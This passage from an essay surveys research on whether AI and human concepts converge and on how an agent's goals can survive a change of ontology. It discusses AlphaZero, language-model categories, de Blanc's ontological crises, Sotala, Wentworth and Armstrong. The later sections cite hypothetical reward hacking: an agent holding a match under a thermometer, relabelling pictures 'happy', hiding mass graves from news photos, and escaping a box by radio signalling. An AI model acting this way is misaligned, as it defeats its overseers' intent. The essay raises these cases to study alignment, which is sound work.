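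They also expect many kinds of minds to use natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, which suits a mind that can't store or transmit much. They offer this only as an intuition. It seems plausible for agents who want to predict one part of the world from another, but agents choose what to predict partly by their goals. A forager who cares only about whether mushrooms are safe doesn't need a variable that explains everything two mushrooms have in common.

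### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) claims that neural networks are converging. It proposes that as networks grow and learn to do more tasks, they approach a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things.

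Different networks produce vectors of different lengths, so researchers can't compare the numbers directly, but they can compare which things each network represents as similar. Suppose we have 1,001 captioned pictures. For each picture, we find the ten other pictures closest to it in a vision model, and the ten other captions closest to its caption in a language model. If two of those ten captions belong to two of those ten pictures, the score for that picture is 0.2. The average over all the pictures is called the *mutual nearest-neighbour* score. It would be 1 if the neighbours always matched, and about 10/1,000 = 0.01 if the models were unrelated.

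Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks were more alike than those that did badly. Using captioned pictures from Wikipedia, they also found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more it resembled vision models. But the similarity reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they leave open whether the gap is noise or a real difference.

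This is better evidence of convergence than a language model's agreement with its own training text, because many of the vision models had learned only from images. Even so, people chose what to photograph and what to mention in the captions. In another test, Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur near each other in photographs. The result roughly matched the arrangement they got from language models, and both resembled human judgements of which colours are alike. But engineers design cameras to record the light that people see. Photographs that included ultraviolet might give an arrangement better suited to blue tits, which can see it.

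Huh and colleagues explain the convergence partly by the number of tasks the networks perform. Many internal representations would let a network do one task well, but fewer would let it do a hundred. This argument relies on usefulness as much as on the structure of the world, since it depends on the networks sharing many goals. Huh and colleagues accept that special-purpose systems might not converge. For example, a program that predicts protein shapes may have little in common with one that keeps a car in its lane. They also point out that developers often try to make AI systems resemble people, which could produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

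### Later tests of convergence

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that network size can inflate similarity scores in two ways. First, measures that compare the overall arrangement of all the items give even unrelated networks a higher score if their vectors have many dimensions compared with the number of items. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks offer 144 chances of a good match, while two 48-layer networks offer 2,304. Unrelated large networks can therefore seem more alike than unrelated small ones.

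To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the items, so that each picture went with the wrong caption, and recalculated the score each time. They counted a similarity only if it was higher than shuffling would normally produce. The trend towards convergence then largely disappeared on measures of overall arrangement. Networks trained on different kinds of data still matched to a significant extent in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*.

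Concepts group similar things, so it matters whether two networks place the same items closest together. But networks that match in this way can still draw the boundaries between concepts differently. For example, two networks could both place whales closest to dolphins, but only one might group whales and dolphins with fish.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a similarity score depends on the items compared as well as on the networks, and that there is no consensus on what the networks are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* suggests that some of the apparent agreement may come from accidental correlations, and that a stronger version of the convergence hypothesis would have to consider what tasks a system uses its representations for. Researchers have mostly tested systems that take in pictures or text. According to *Platonic Representation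 Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), it is still largely unexplored whether systems that predict the effects of actions also converge. Such systems would make a good test of the usefulness view, because researchers could give them different goals in the same surroundings.

### What AlphaZero learned without human games

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself. It had never seen a human game, and nothing in its training rewarded playing like a person. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that they could still accurately predict many human chess concepts from its internal states. AlphaZero can't have copied these concepts from people, so this is some of the best evidence for convergence. But AlphaZero and human players follow the same rules and both try to win, so we can't tell from this result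 whether they converged because of the structure of chess or because of their shared goal.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked instead for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. AlphaZero chooses its moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues searched for concepts in four steps:

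1. They picked positions on which a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero preferred different moves. For each, they compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with worse ones it had considered.
2. They looked for a vector *v* such that *v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at each move, where *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the network's internal states along the better and the worse continuation. Many vectors satisfy this, so they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which makes most of the entries zero.
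3. They tested whether another agent could learn the concept. They took an early version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right move in positions that illustrate the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They tested whether the concept was new. They kept it only if they could reconstruct *v* more accurately from the network's states in AlphaZero's games than from its states in human games. This eliminated 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

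They then tried to teach some of the surviving concepts to four grandmasters who have held world titles, including Vladimir Kramnik and Dommaraju Gukesh. Each grandmaster tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

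| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before the teaching and 47% afterwards. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, but their counts imply at least 0.3 if we treat the concepts as independent, so the gain is less certain than reported.

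The study also had no control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's moves may have just prompted the players to look for stranger ideas, and that some puzzles may have been harder than others. They describe the result as a proof of concept.

One of the concepts involves provoking a small weakness that makes a surprising sacrifice possible much later. In one puzzle, White attacks with a bishop only to make Black advance a pawn, then retreats. The pawn's advance exposes Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight several moves later. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before being taught it and two of four afterwards. Chess players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the way AlphaZero combined such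 ideas surprised this player. Schut and colleagues say that their descriptions may not fully capture the concept, so people may be able to learn it from examples even though they can't yet define it.

The study provides little evidence about concepts that people could never acquire, because the third step removed those that another network couldn't readily learn. The removed concepts may include some that people could never acquire, as well as many that were just useless.

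Schut, Tomašev and colleagues' 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, suggests that AlphaZero's concepts differ from ours because of its objectives and abilities. AlphaZero learned by playing an opponent as good as itself, and its training didn't reward winning quickly. People get tired and have limited time, so a player who is ahead will often simplify the position. They also play against other people, so a player in a drawn position may complicate it, hoping the opponent will make a mistake. Queloz would expect differences like these to produce different conceptual needs. But the preprint's explanation is a conjecture, since the study didn't vary AlphaZero's objectives. Researchers could test it by training two otherwise identical programs, one with a penalty for long games, and checking whether their concepts differ.

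### Compression and human categories

Language models may leave out different detail than human categories do. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 models with data from three classic psychology studies of the 1970s, in which people judged how well items such as *robin* or *chair* fit categories such as *bird* or *furniture*. The data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. Shani and colleagues needed access to the models' internal vectors, so they could test only openly available models, the largest with 72 billion adjustable parameters.

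Shani and colleagues first used a standard algorithm, *k-means*, to sort each model's vectors for the items into as many clusters as there were human categories. They then measured how well the clusters matched the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The models averaged about 0.45 with the vector for each word on its own, and about 0.55 at their best layer with the words in a sentence.

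Word2Vec and GloVe, much simpler systems from the 2010s that learn from which words appear near each other, did about as well as the recent models. This supports the suspicion that agreement with human categories comes largely from patterns in human writing. BERT-large, which learned mainly by filling in missing words, scored 0.60 and matched or beat next-word prediction models a hundred times its size. Its training task or its architecture may explain this, but the study can't separate their effects.

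The models were much worse at capturing which members of a category are typical. People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues checked whether a model's vector for "robin" was also closer than its vector for "penguin" to its vector for "bird". The correlation between this closeness and human ratings was below 0.2 for most models, though it was 0.38 for BERT. This suggests a real difference between the models and people, but a model might still answer correctly if asked which bird is more typical.

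Shani and colleagues also scored each grouping for efficiency, with a measure related to the one that Zaslavsky and colleagues applied to colour words. A lower score is better:

ℒ = complexity + β × distortion.

*Complexity* is again the number of bits of information that an item's category gives about which item it is, so a system of 32 equal-sized categories has a complexity of log₂ 32 = 5 bits. *Distortion* is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the average vector for its category. β is the weight given to distortion, which Shani and colleagues set to 1.

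The models' clusters always scored better than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep apparently inefficient categories because these help them reason flexibly. But the models' clusters scored better partly because of the method. The k-means algorithm is designed to minimize distortion, and Shani and colleagues also used the models' vectors to measure the distortion of the human categories, which people had no reason to fit to those vectors. A fairer comparison would measure the distortion of human categories by how similar the items seem to people.

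They may still be right about human categories. They found no correlation between a model's efficiency score and its performance on a broad knowledge test, so compressing well in this sense doesn't seem to make a model more capable. Someone who holds the usefulness view would expect this, because how useful a concept is depends on which details a person or model needs to keep.

### New words for machine concepts

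In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts. They recommend inventing words for machine concepts that people want to understand and for human concepts that people want to teach machines. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues think a new word, such as "sentiment-M", would have reminded the researchers that the network's concept probably differs from ours. They add that a good new word has to be general enough to use often but specific enough to be informative.

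Researchers have added new words to a language model's vocabulary. For each word, they adjusted only the vector that represents it, using examples of better and worse responses. They could then use the word in ordinary instructions to the model. One word controlled the length of responses and another made them more varied. A third stood for responses the model itself rates as good, so that people could ask for one and study what the model produced. This is a practical way to introduce an invented word, such as "gloobish", for something a system responds to.

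The experiments show that the method can work, but they don't establish the premise. People already have concepts of length and variety. The word for a good response comes closer to naming a machine concept, but a reader would still have to work out what the responses have in common, and might mistake a familiar concept for the machine's.

Hewitt and colleagues also argue against the view that machine and human concepts will converge as models grow. They think machines that surpass us will probably have more concepts we lack. Their example is move 37 of the second game between DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, and Lee Sedol in 2016, which AlphaGo played and which astonished expert players. But a machine doesn't need new concepts to surpass people. As Schut and colleagues acknowledge, it may just have more computing power.

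This prediction is compatible with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, because Huh and colleagues mostly measured how closely networks resemble one another. Networks could become more like one another while becoming less like us. For example, two programs that taught themselves chess might both discover a concept that human players lack. That would be evidence that the concept helps to win at chess.

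## How goals can survive a change of ontology

AlphaZero could form whatever concepts helped it win at chess without changing its goal, because the rules of chess define winning. Most goals aren't defined by fixed rules. People state them in the concepts they have, and may later come to model the world without those concepts. For example, a family that wants to comfort the ghost in its attic has to decide what to do after it stops believing in ghosts.

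An agent in this position faces an *ontological crisis*. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined that goal in terms of the movement of atoms. If they replace its model with a quantum one, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all. The agent's utility function, which assigns a value to each state of the world, then has nothing to apply to.

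One way to avoid the problem is to define utility by what the agent perceives, because its sensors can stay the same when its model changes. AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Marcus Hutter, for example, always tries to maximise the values it receives through a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent usually want it to change the world, and the reward is only a proxy for those changes. An agent that aimed only at a certain thermometer reading could hold a match under the thermometer. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), which studies agents that revise their beliefs about causes, includes utility as a special variable in the agent's model and suggests that we can perhaps assume an agent can always determine its own utility. This assumption is convenient for studying how agents learn about causes, but it removes the difficulty that concerned de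 Blanc.

Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that researchers have treated several different problems as one. A new model may describe the same things in finer detail, as when physicists replaced atoms with subatomic particles. The context may change, as when someone points a finger in a culture where the gesture is very rude rather than harmless. Or the thing a goal refers to may turn out not to exist, as when a system has to find someone's sister and learns that the person has no sister. Pärnpuu thought at the time that none of this had yet become a practical problem, because programmers could still step in whenever a system needed a new way of representing the world.

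### De Blanc's map from the new model to the old one

De Blanc looks for a function φ that translates each state of the new model, *O*₁, into the terms of the old model, *O*₀, where the utility function *U* still applies. The agent's new utility function is *U* ∘ φ, so it values a new state as much as it valued the old states that φ matches with it.

He works this out for *finite state models*, which have a limited number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent observes something. Chance can play a part in both the movement and the observation. Each model therefore consists of

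- a matrix *T*(*x*) for each action *x*, which gives the probability of every next state from every current state, and
- a matrix *A*, which gives the probability of every observation in every state.

The agent has the same actions and possible observations in both models. De Blanc also allows φ to match one new state with several old ones, each with some probability.

He wants φ to depend on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. If the models differ only in their labels, φ should match their states one to one, and if they differ slightly, it should nearly do so. To measure how close φ comes, he adds a function φ⁻¹ from old states to new ones, which doesn't have to be a true inverse. With a good pair of functions, each model can be used to approximate the other's predictions. For example, to predict what an action will do from a new state, the agent can translate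 that state into old terms with φ, apply the old model's matrix for the action, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The result should be close to what the new model predicts.

De Blanc measures closeness with the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*,

*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P* log(*P*/*Q*),

which says how badly the probabilities *Q* predict outcomes whose true probabilities are *P*. It is zero if the two are the same. For matrices, he adds up the divergences of the columns. He then looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that make this total as small as possible:

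Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *D*(*T*₁(*x*) ‖ φ⁻¹ *T*₀(*x*) φ) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀ φ) + Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *D*(*T*₀(*x*) ‖ φ *T*₁(*x*) φ⁻¹) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁ φ⁻¹).

The sums compare the models' predictions about states, and the terms with *A* compare their predictions about observations. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra matrix of the wrong size in each of the observation terms, but his explanation makes clear what he meant.)

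### The corridor with a fifth place

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to go past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so *U* is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places.

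His program searched for φ by starting from random values and making small improvements. It didn't always reach the same answer, and the best of ten runs gave this matrix, in which each column shows how φ translates one of the five new places:

| | New place 1 | New place 2 | New place 3 | New place 4 | New place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old place 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
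| Old place 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old place 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only the fifth new place corresponds to the old right end, so it gets a utility of 1 and the others get 0. The agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect.

The translation works less well in the middle. When the agent moves right from the third of the five places, it reaches the fourth. φ treats the third place as about equally likely to be old place 2 or old place 3. Moving right in the old model leads to old place 3 or old place 4, and φ⁻¹ turns these back into new places. The resulting probabilities are 36% for the fourth place, 50% for the fifth and 14% for staying in the third. Since the agent is certain to reach the fourth, this column adds log₂(1/0.36), or about 1.5 bits, to the total. De Blanc remarks that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original.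 This is true of the ends, but the third place comes back as itself only 28% of the time.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and doesn't claim to have solved the problem. The method takes too much computation for large models, and he leaves open what to do if the agent gets new sensors or the models divide time differently.

### What the structure of the models leaves out

The right end is an easy case because the agent can see it. Suppose the agent's goal had been to stand at the third of the four places. The same matrix then gives the fourth of the five places a utility of 1 and the third about 0.5. This is right if the agent wanted to be one step from the right end. But perhaps it wanted to be at a lamp two steps from the left end. It should then go to the third place, but the translated goal would lead it to the fourth. Both descriptions picked out the same place in the old model, so *U*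 doesn't record which one mattered, and comparing the two models can't recover that information.

The family with the ghost has a similar problem. Suppose they believed that the ghost bangs on the wall when it is upset and that latching the shutter calms it, but then learn that the noise is the shutter, which bangs in the wind when it is loose. Their old and new models have the same structure, so de Blanc's method matches the upset ghost with the loose shutter and turns the goal of comforting the ghost into the goal of latching the shutter. That is a good translation if the family wanted a quiet night, but not if they cared about the ghost, since they now think there is nobody to comfort.

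*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a more exact kind of translation, for a person and an AI system with different ontologies. Each ontology scores events on a list of features, and a *linear ontology translation* is a linear function that calculates the person's scores from the system's. If the person counts clean dishes and the system counts clean plates and clean cups separately, the function adds the system's two counts. A person who values each clean dish at 2 then values each clean plate and each clean cup at 2. No such function exists if the person distinguishes between events that the system scores identically. But even an exact translation would not help the family, because the looseness of the shutter would perfectly predict how upset they thought the ghost was.

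### Sotala on concepts and rewards

Kaj Sotala's *Concept Safety* (2019) collects four posts from 2015 on the idea that concepts and ontologies are tools for achieving our values. The third post starts from reinforcement learning, the theory of how an agent can learn from rewards, which distinguishes the reward of a state from its *value*, the total reward the agent can expect from there on. A state with no reward of its own may have a value of 5 because the agent can move from it to a state with a reward of 5. Sotala thinks an agent will develop concepts that group together states from which it can get similar rewards by taking similar actions.

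Sotala's example is a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games. In *Space Invaders*, its network represented positions with similar values in similar ways, even when they looked different on the screen, and it separated positions that looked alike but had different values. A network trained to estimate value would be expected to do this, so the example shows only that concepts can form this way, not that human concepts do. He says that people also form concepts through curiosity and learning that isn't directed by any particular reward.

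On his account, our values are concepts too. They group situations that rewarded us in the past and that we now find rewarding in themselves. For example, parents may praise a child for sharing toys until the child enjoys sharing even without praise.

Sotala then asks what happens to our values when our concepts gain a dimension. Young children confuse the volume of a drink with its height in the glass. Learning to tell these apart changes few of their values, though they may choose a different glass of juice. The invention of the aeroplane was more disruptive, because people had to ask how far up the ownership of land extends. Sotala thinks they answered by considering which way of redrawing the concept would best serve what they already valued. Similarly, creatures in a flat world who forbid entry to a certain rectangle may discover a third dimension. Whether they should also forbid the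 space above the rectangle depends on why they forbade the rectangle. If they did so because it contains monsters, they need to know how high the monsters can reach.

Sotala's proposal resembles Brigandt's rule that changing a concept's meaning is rational if it helps achieve the goal the concept is used for, but Sotala takes into account everything the agent values, not just the goal of one concept.

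### The airspace above a chicken farm

Sotala admits that he is guessing at how people reasoned about aeroplanes. He supposes they noticed that a plane flying high enough doesn't harm the landowner, that nobody could fly if pilots needed permission from every owner below, and that a ban would have been almost impossible to enforce before radar. We can check some of this against the U.S. Supreme Court's reasoning in *United States v. Causby* (1946).

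In 1942 the army and navy began using an airport outside Greensboro, North Carolina, near the Causbys' chicken farm. The approach to one runway passed 83 feet above the family's land and 67 feet above their house. About 150 chickens died after flying into the walls in fright, and the family gave up the business.

Sotala's example is misleading in one respect. Long before there were aeroplanes, a common-law doctrine held that a landowner's property extended upwards without limit, so the judges had to reject an existing answer to the question about height rather than fill a gap. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the doctrine "has no place in the modern world", since it would expose every transcontinental flight to countless lawsuits and hold back air travel. These reasons are close to Sotala's second guess. The opinion doesn't mention the difficulty of enforcing a ban.

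Congress also helped redraw the concept, by opening the navigable airspace to the public in a 1926 law, amended in 1938. This airspace began at the minimum safe altitude, which for air carriers was 500 feet by day and 1,000 feet at night. The planes over the farm were far below that. The judges decided that landowners own at least as much of the air as they can use in connection with the land, because otherwise they could not put up buildings or plant trees. The government takes some of their property if its flights are so low and frequent that they directly interfere with the use of the land. The judges didn't specify where the owner's airspace ends, and they sent the case back for a lower court to describe what the government had taken. Two justices dissented. Smithsonian Magazine reports that William O. Douglas's colleagues had expected him to write a narrower opinion, and that his reasons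 for extending the Causbys' claim to the air itself are still unclear.

The case supports Sotala's main idea, since the judges worked out what landowners and travellers each need from the air. But they didn't simply choose the boundary with the greatest total benefit. Using a military airport in wartime was presumably worth far more than the $2,000 the lower court had awarded, and the judges still found that the government had taken the Causbys' property. Sotala can reply that people value ownership as well as convenience, and he includes a right to ownership among the things they find rewarding. In that case, though, people are relying on the concept of ownership while they decide how to redraw it.

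De Blanc's method would probably have led to the doctrine the judges rejected. Suppose the old model of a farm records only where people are on a map. The obvious way to preserve its predictions about movement is to ignore height, so that a plane 10,000 feet above the farm counts as on the farm and its pilot as a trespasser. The old model doesn't record that owners object to trespassers for trampling crops and disturbing animals. Sotala's method takes these reasons into account, but it can't replace a predictive model. The judges had to know how low the planes flew and what the noise did to the chickens before they could say which boundary would protect the farm.

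### Doubtful values and old errors

Sotala's other main example is a physicist who learns from quantum mechanics that location is not a fundamental or well-defined property. The physicist doesn't conclude that it is safe to jump from a sixth-floor window, and redefining "location" wouldn't change the effects of the fall. Sotala explains that the physicist still wants to be healthy and see friends, and that thinking in classical terms serves those wishes better.

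One reader of the post asked whether quantum physics really implies that food has no location. It doesn't, and it also predicts that people who jump from windows will fall. The physicist's everyday concepts remain good approximations, so this is a mild crisis at most. People can keep using a concept that their best theory doesn't treat as fundamental, but this example doesn't show what they should do if the new theory has nothing even roughly like the old concept.

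Sotala wants an artificial agent to reason as the physicist does. Suppose people have taught it to stay in a box, which they described in classical terms. After the agent learns quantum mechanics, it should revise its concepts in whatever way produces the most reward, but its reward function should still be "defined over the old model". The agent would then gain no reward by deciding that "inside" is a confused notion and leaving the box. Sotala says he has no rigorous account of how to achieve this.

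A reward defined over the old model also inherits the model's mistakes. Suppose the old model includes walls and moving objects but no radio waves, and the agent finds that it can transmit signals by switching its own circuits on and off. The agent is still in the box according to the old model, so it loses no reward, even though it has escaped the limit on its influence that the box was built to impose. The same problem arises in the corridor. According to the four-place model, an agent that starts at the left end and moves right three times has reached the right end. In the real corridor it is one step short and can see that it is at neither end, which is impossible under the old model. The old model therefore either rewards the agent for being in the wrong place or leaves the reward undefined.

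The values that the agent consults may also be in doubt. Quantum mechanics doesn't change the physicist's friendships, but Pärnpuu imagines a devout Christian who has helped the poor, gone to church and chosen an occupation because of what the Bible says, and who then stops believing in God. She can no longer decide whether to help the poor by asking what God wants, so she needs some value that didn't depend on her faith. She may keep helping them because she cares about the common good.

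Sotala's method therefore suits a crisis that leaves some of an agent's values intact. The agent can revise one concept while relying on the others, and examine those later. This is how people usually manage, but it doesn't guarantee a good result. Each revision could be reasonable by the agent's values at the time, and the agent could still end up with values it would have rejected at the start. Sotala also agreed with a reader who said that his approach shifts the difficulty to choosing the initial goal. People would have to state that goal using a poor model of the world, and it would still have to lead to good results after the agent had become far more intelligent than they are.

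### Crises in human values

LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives the loss of religious faith as a clear human example. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote about such crises in people in 2012, disagreed. He thought that a world of people and objects is the same as a world of gods, people and objects with the number of gods set to zero. Physics requires a much larger change, because it describes the world without mentioning people. This comparison measures how much the model changes, but the severity of a crisis also depends on how many of someone's goals used the missing concepts. A believer who arranged her whole life around God may lose more of her goals than a physicist who learns about quarks.

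Dai compared people to a robot that collects coins. The robot's goal refers to coins, so the robot stops working when a prankster replaces its model of the world with particle physics. People's goals also use terms that physics doesn't. In everyday thinking, pain is like a label attached to a person, but a collection of particles has no such label. Dai thought that people have avoided the problem by keeping their everyday ontology and adding formulas from physics where these improve their predictions. For example, an engineer can use relativity to correct the clocks on a satellite and still care about her children without having to say which particles they consist of.

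This seems a sensible way to live, and people can want a table without finding tables in fundamental physics. Boyd's view of kinds explains why, since a category can support reliable inferences without being fundamental. Dai doubted that the arrangement would last if people could copy or merge minds. Suppose someone makes an exact copy of you, and either you or the copy must have a painful operation. Your concern for yourself was never precise enough to determine whether it covers the copy. Dai took seriously the possibility that some of our values have no principled translation. It is too early to conclude that, but the copying example shows a gap in the concept of a self that more physics would not fill.

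People could also make the opposite mistake of preserving a concept where it no longer helps. Kulveit (2025), in *Do Not Tile the Lightcone with Your Confused Ontology*, worries that people are giving AI systems a human sense of self. Such systems don't need to feel isolated from others or to identify with a single running copy, but they might do so because people model them on humans. If he is right, the concept of a self will have outlived the conditions that made it useful, much like Queloz's concept of honour.

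### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth considers an AI system that has to serve someone else's goals. People's values are mostly about things they infer and can't directly observe. For example, they want other people to be happy, not just to look happy. They may also hope that someone who went missing ten years ago is living well, even though they will never find out. Such values depend on latent variables in a person's model of the world, and the system has a different model. The *pointers problem* is to say which things in the world, or in the system's model, correspond to the person's latent variables, and what makes them correspond.

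Asking people what they want doesn't solve this. If the system asks people to rank possible worlds from pictures, they won't notice a genocide that the pictures leave out. If they give low ranks to the few worlds where mass graves appear in news photographs, the system may learn that people want such killings kept out of the news. It could instead ask them to rank its possible actions, but they can't foresee all the effects, and some actions won't fit their model of the world, just as plans for genetic engineering wouldn't have fit anyone's model in a premodern society.

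Watching how people behave also leaves gaps, because we can't tell from someone's choices how much they value the happiness of people those choices don't affect. Paul de Font-Reaulx likewise argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) that many sets of values are compatible with what people do.

Wentworth concludes that the system will make worse predictions if it uses the person's model, but that the person's values may not be defined if it uses its own. He thinks some concepts can still be translated. The concept *tree* picks out a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and anyone who examines one tree can predict things about others, so even an alien with a very different model could recognise the pattern. The concept *ghost*, by contrast, probably corresponds to nothing. Wentworth's later work on natural latents gives conditions that guarantee that one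 agent's variable can be recovered from another's.

This is an advantage over de Blanc's method, which always matches a new state with some old state and so can never show that a goal's object is missing from the new ontology. But the family must still decide what to do about the ghost. They might give up the goal, or find that they had wanted a peaceful house all along.

### Concepts with several heirs

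In Filan's interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, uses *model splintering* for cases in which the features behind a goal break down, and *concept extrapolation* for extending the goal's concepts to the new situation. He places these cases on a continuum, from the question whether a repainted car is still a car to radical changes of ontology. Some concepts have one obvious successor, as the old concept of energy does in relativity. Others have several, as with the everyday idea of heat, which led both to the temperature that physicists measure and to the sensation that neuroscientists study.

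Armstrong proposes that an AI system should notice when features that used to occur together no longer do, and then produce several candidates for its goal. In his example, a system gets a reward for pictures labelled "happy", and the people in every picture it has seen with that label are smiling. It then learns to change the labels, so it can put "happy" on a picture of someone who isn't smiling. Its original reward could have been for the smile or for the label.

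Identifying the candidates is harder than it looks. Suppose a system learns to tell pictures of a zero above a zero from pictures of a 1 above a 1. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower one. But each curve of each zero would be enough to sort the pictures, so there are hundreds of features. Armstrong reports that later, unlabelled pictures can narrow these down. If the system sees many pictures of a zero above a 1, the useful candidates are the upper digit and the lower digit. If it sees digits whose left and right halves don't match, it should consider other candidates. The system can therefore learn from the world which features vary independently, but not which of them people wanted.

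*CoinRun* (2023) tests the idea in a simple video game where the only reward comes from collecting a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, so the rewards fit both the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the right end. A standard agent trained on 100,000 levels pursued the wrong goal when the coin was elsewhere. Another agent, which used an algorithm for concept extrapolation, kept learning in the new levels without rewards and arrived at two candidate goals. Its designers then gave it one bit of information to choose between them. It went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent got stuck.

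That is an impressive use of one bit, but the designers could supply it only because they knew what they wanted. A more cautious version of the agent did not use the bit and maximised the average of the two candidate rewards. This is reasonable if the agent can both collect the coin and reach the right end. If it could do only one, averaging would give equal weight to the designers' real goal and the accidental one.

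Armstrong's favourite example of success is the statement that "all men are created equal", which people later extended to support votes for women. He concedes that this seems to contradict what the people who wrote it intended, but thinks there is a fairly straight line from the statement to the extension. Most people today will agree that the extension was an improvement, but they are judging it by values they hold partly because it happened, and many of the men who signed the statement would have called it a mistake. The fact that a concept developed in a certain direction doesn't show that its first users had reason to want this.

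*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that any fixed statement of values will fail, because AI systems create situations that nobody could have anticipated when writing it. For example, once millions of people use AI to produce text, it starts to matter ethically whether a person wrote something. "Transparency" used to mean giving a clear explanation, but the concept splits in two when a system can give clear explanations that it has made up. The paper argues that retraining on new data isn't enough, because the categories themselves change meaning. The transparency example looks much like Newton's "mass", which covered two properties that went together until physicists studied faster bodies. It is a reason not to fix a definition in advance, but an agent that noticed the split could still ask people which kind of transparency they need.

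Some recent agents treat their goals as open questions. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles in which nobody tells the agent what its actions do or what counts as success. The agent works out what kinds of objects there are and how they behave, and it keeps a list of candidate goals alongside this model, so it can change its ontology without being tied to a goal stated in the old one. But each puzzle has a success condition that doesn't depend on how the agent describes the objects, so the agent can find out whether it guessed correctly. The family in the haunted house has no such test, and can only work out what it had wanted to achieve by comforting a ghost.
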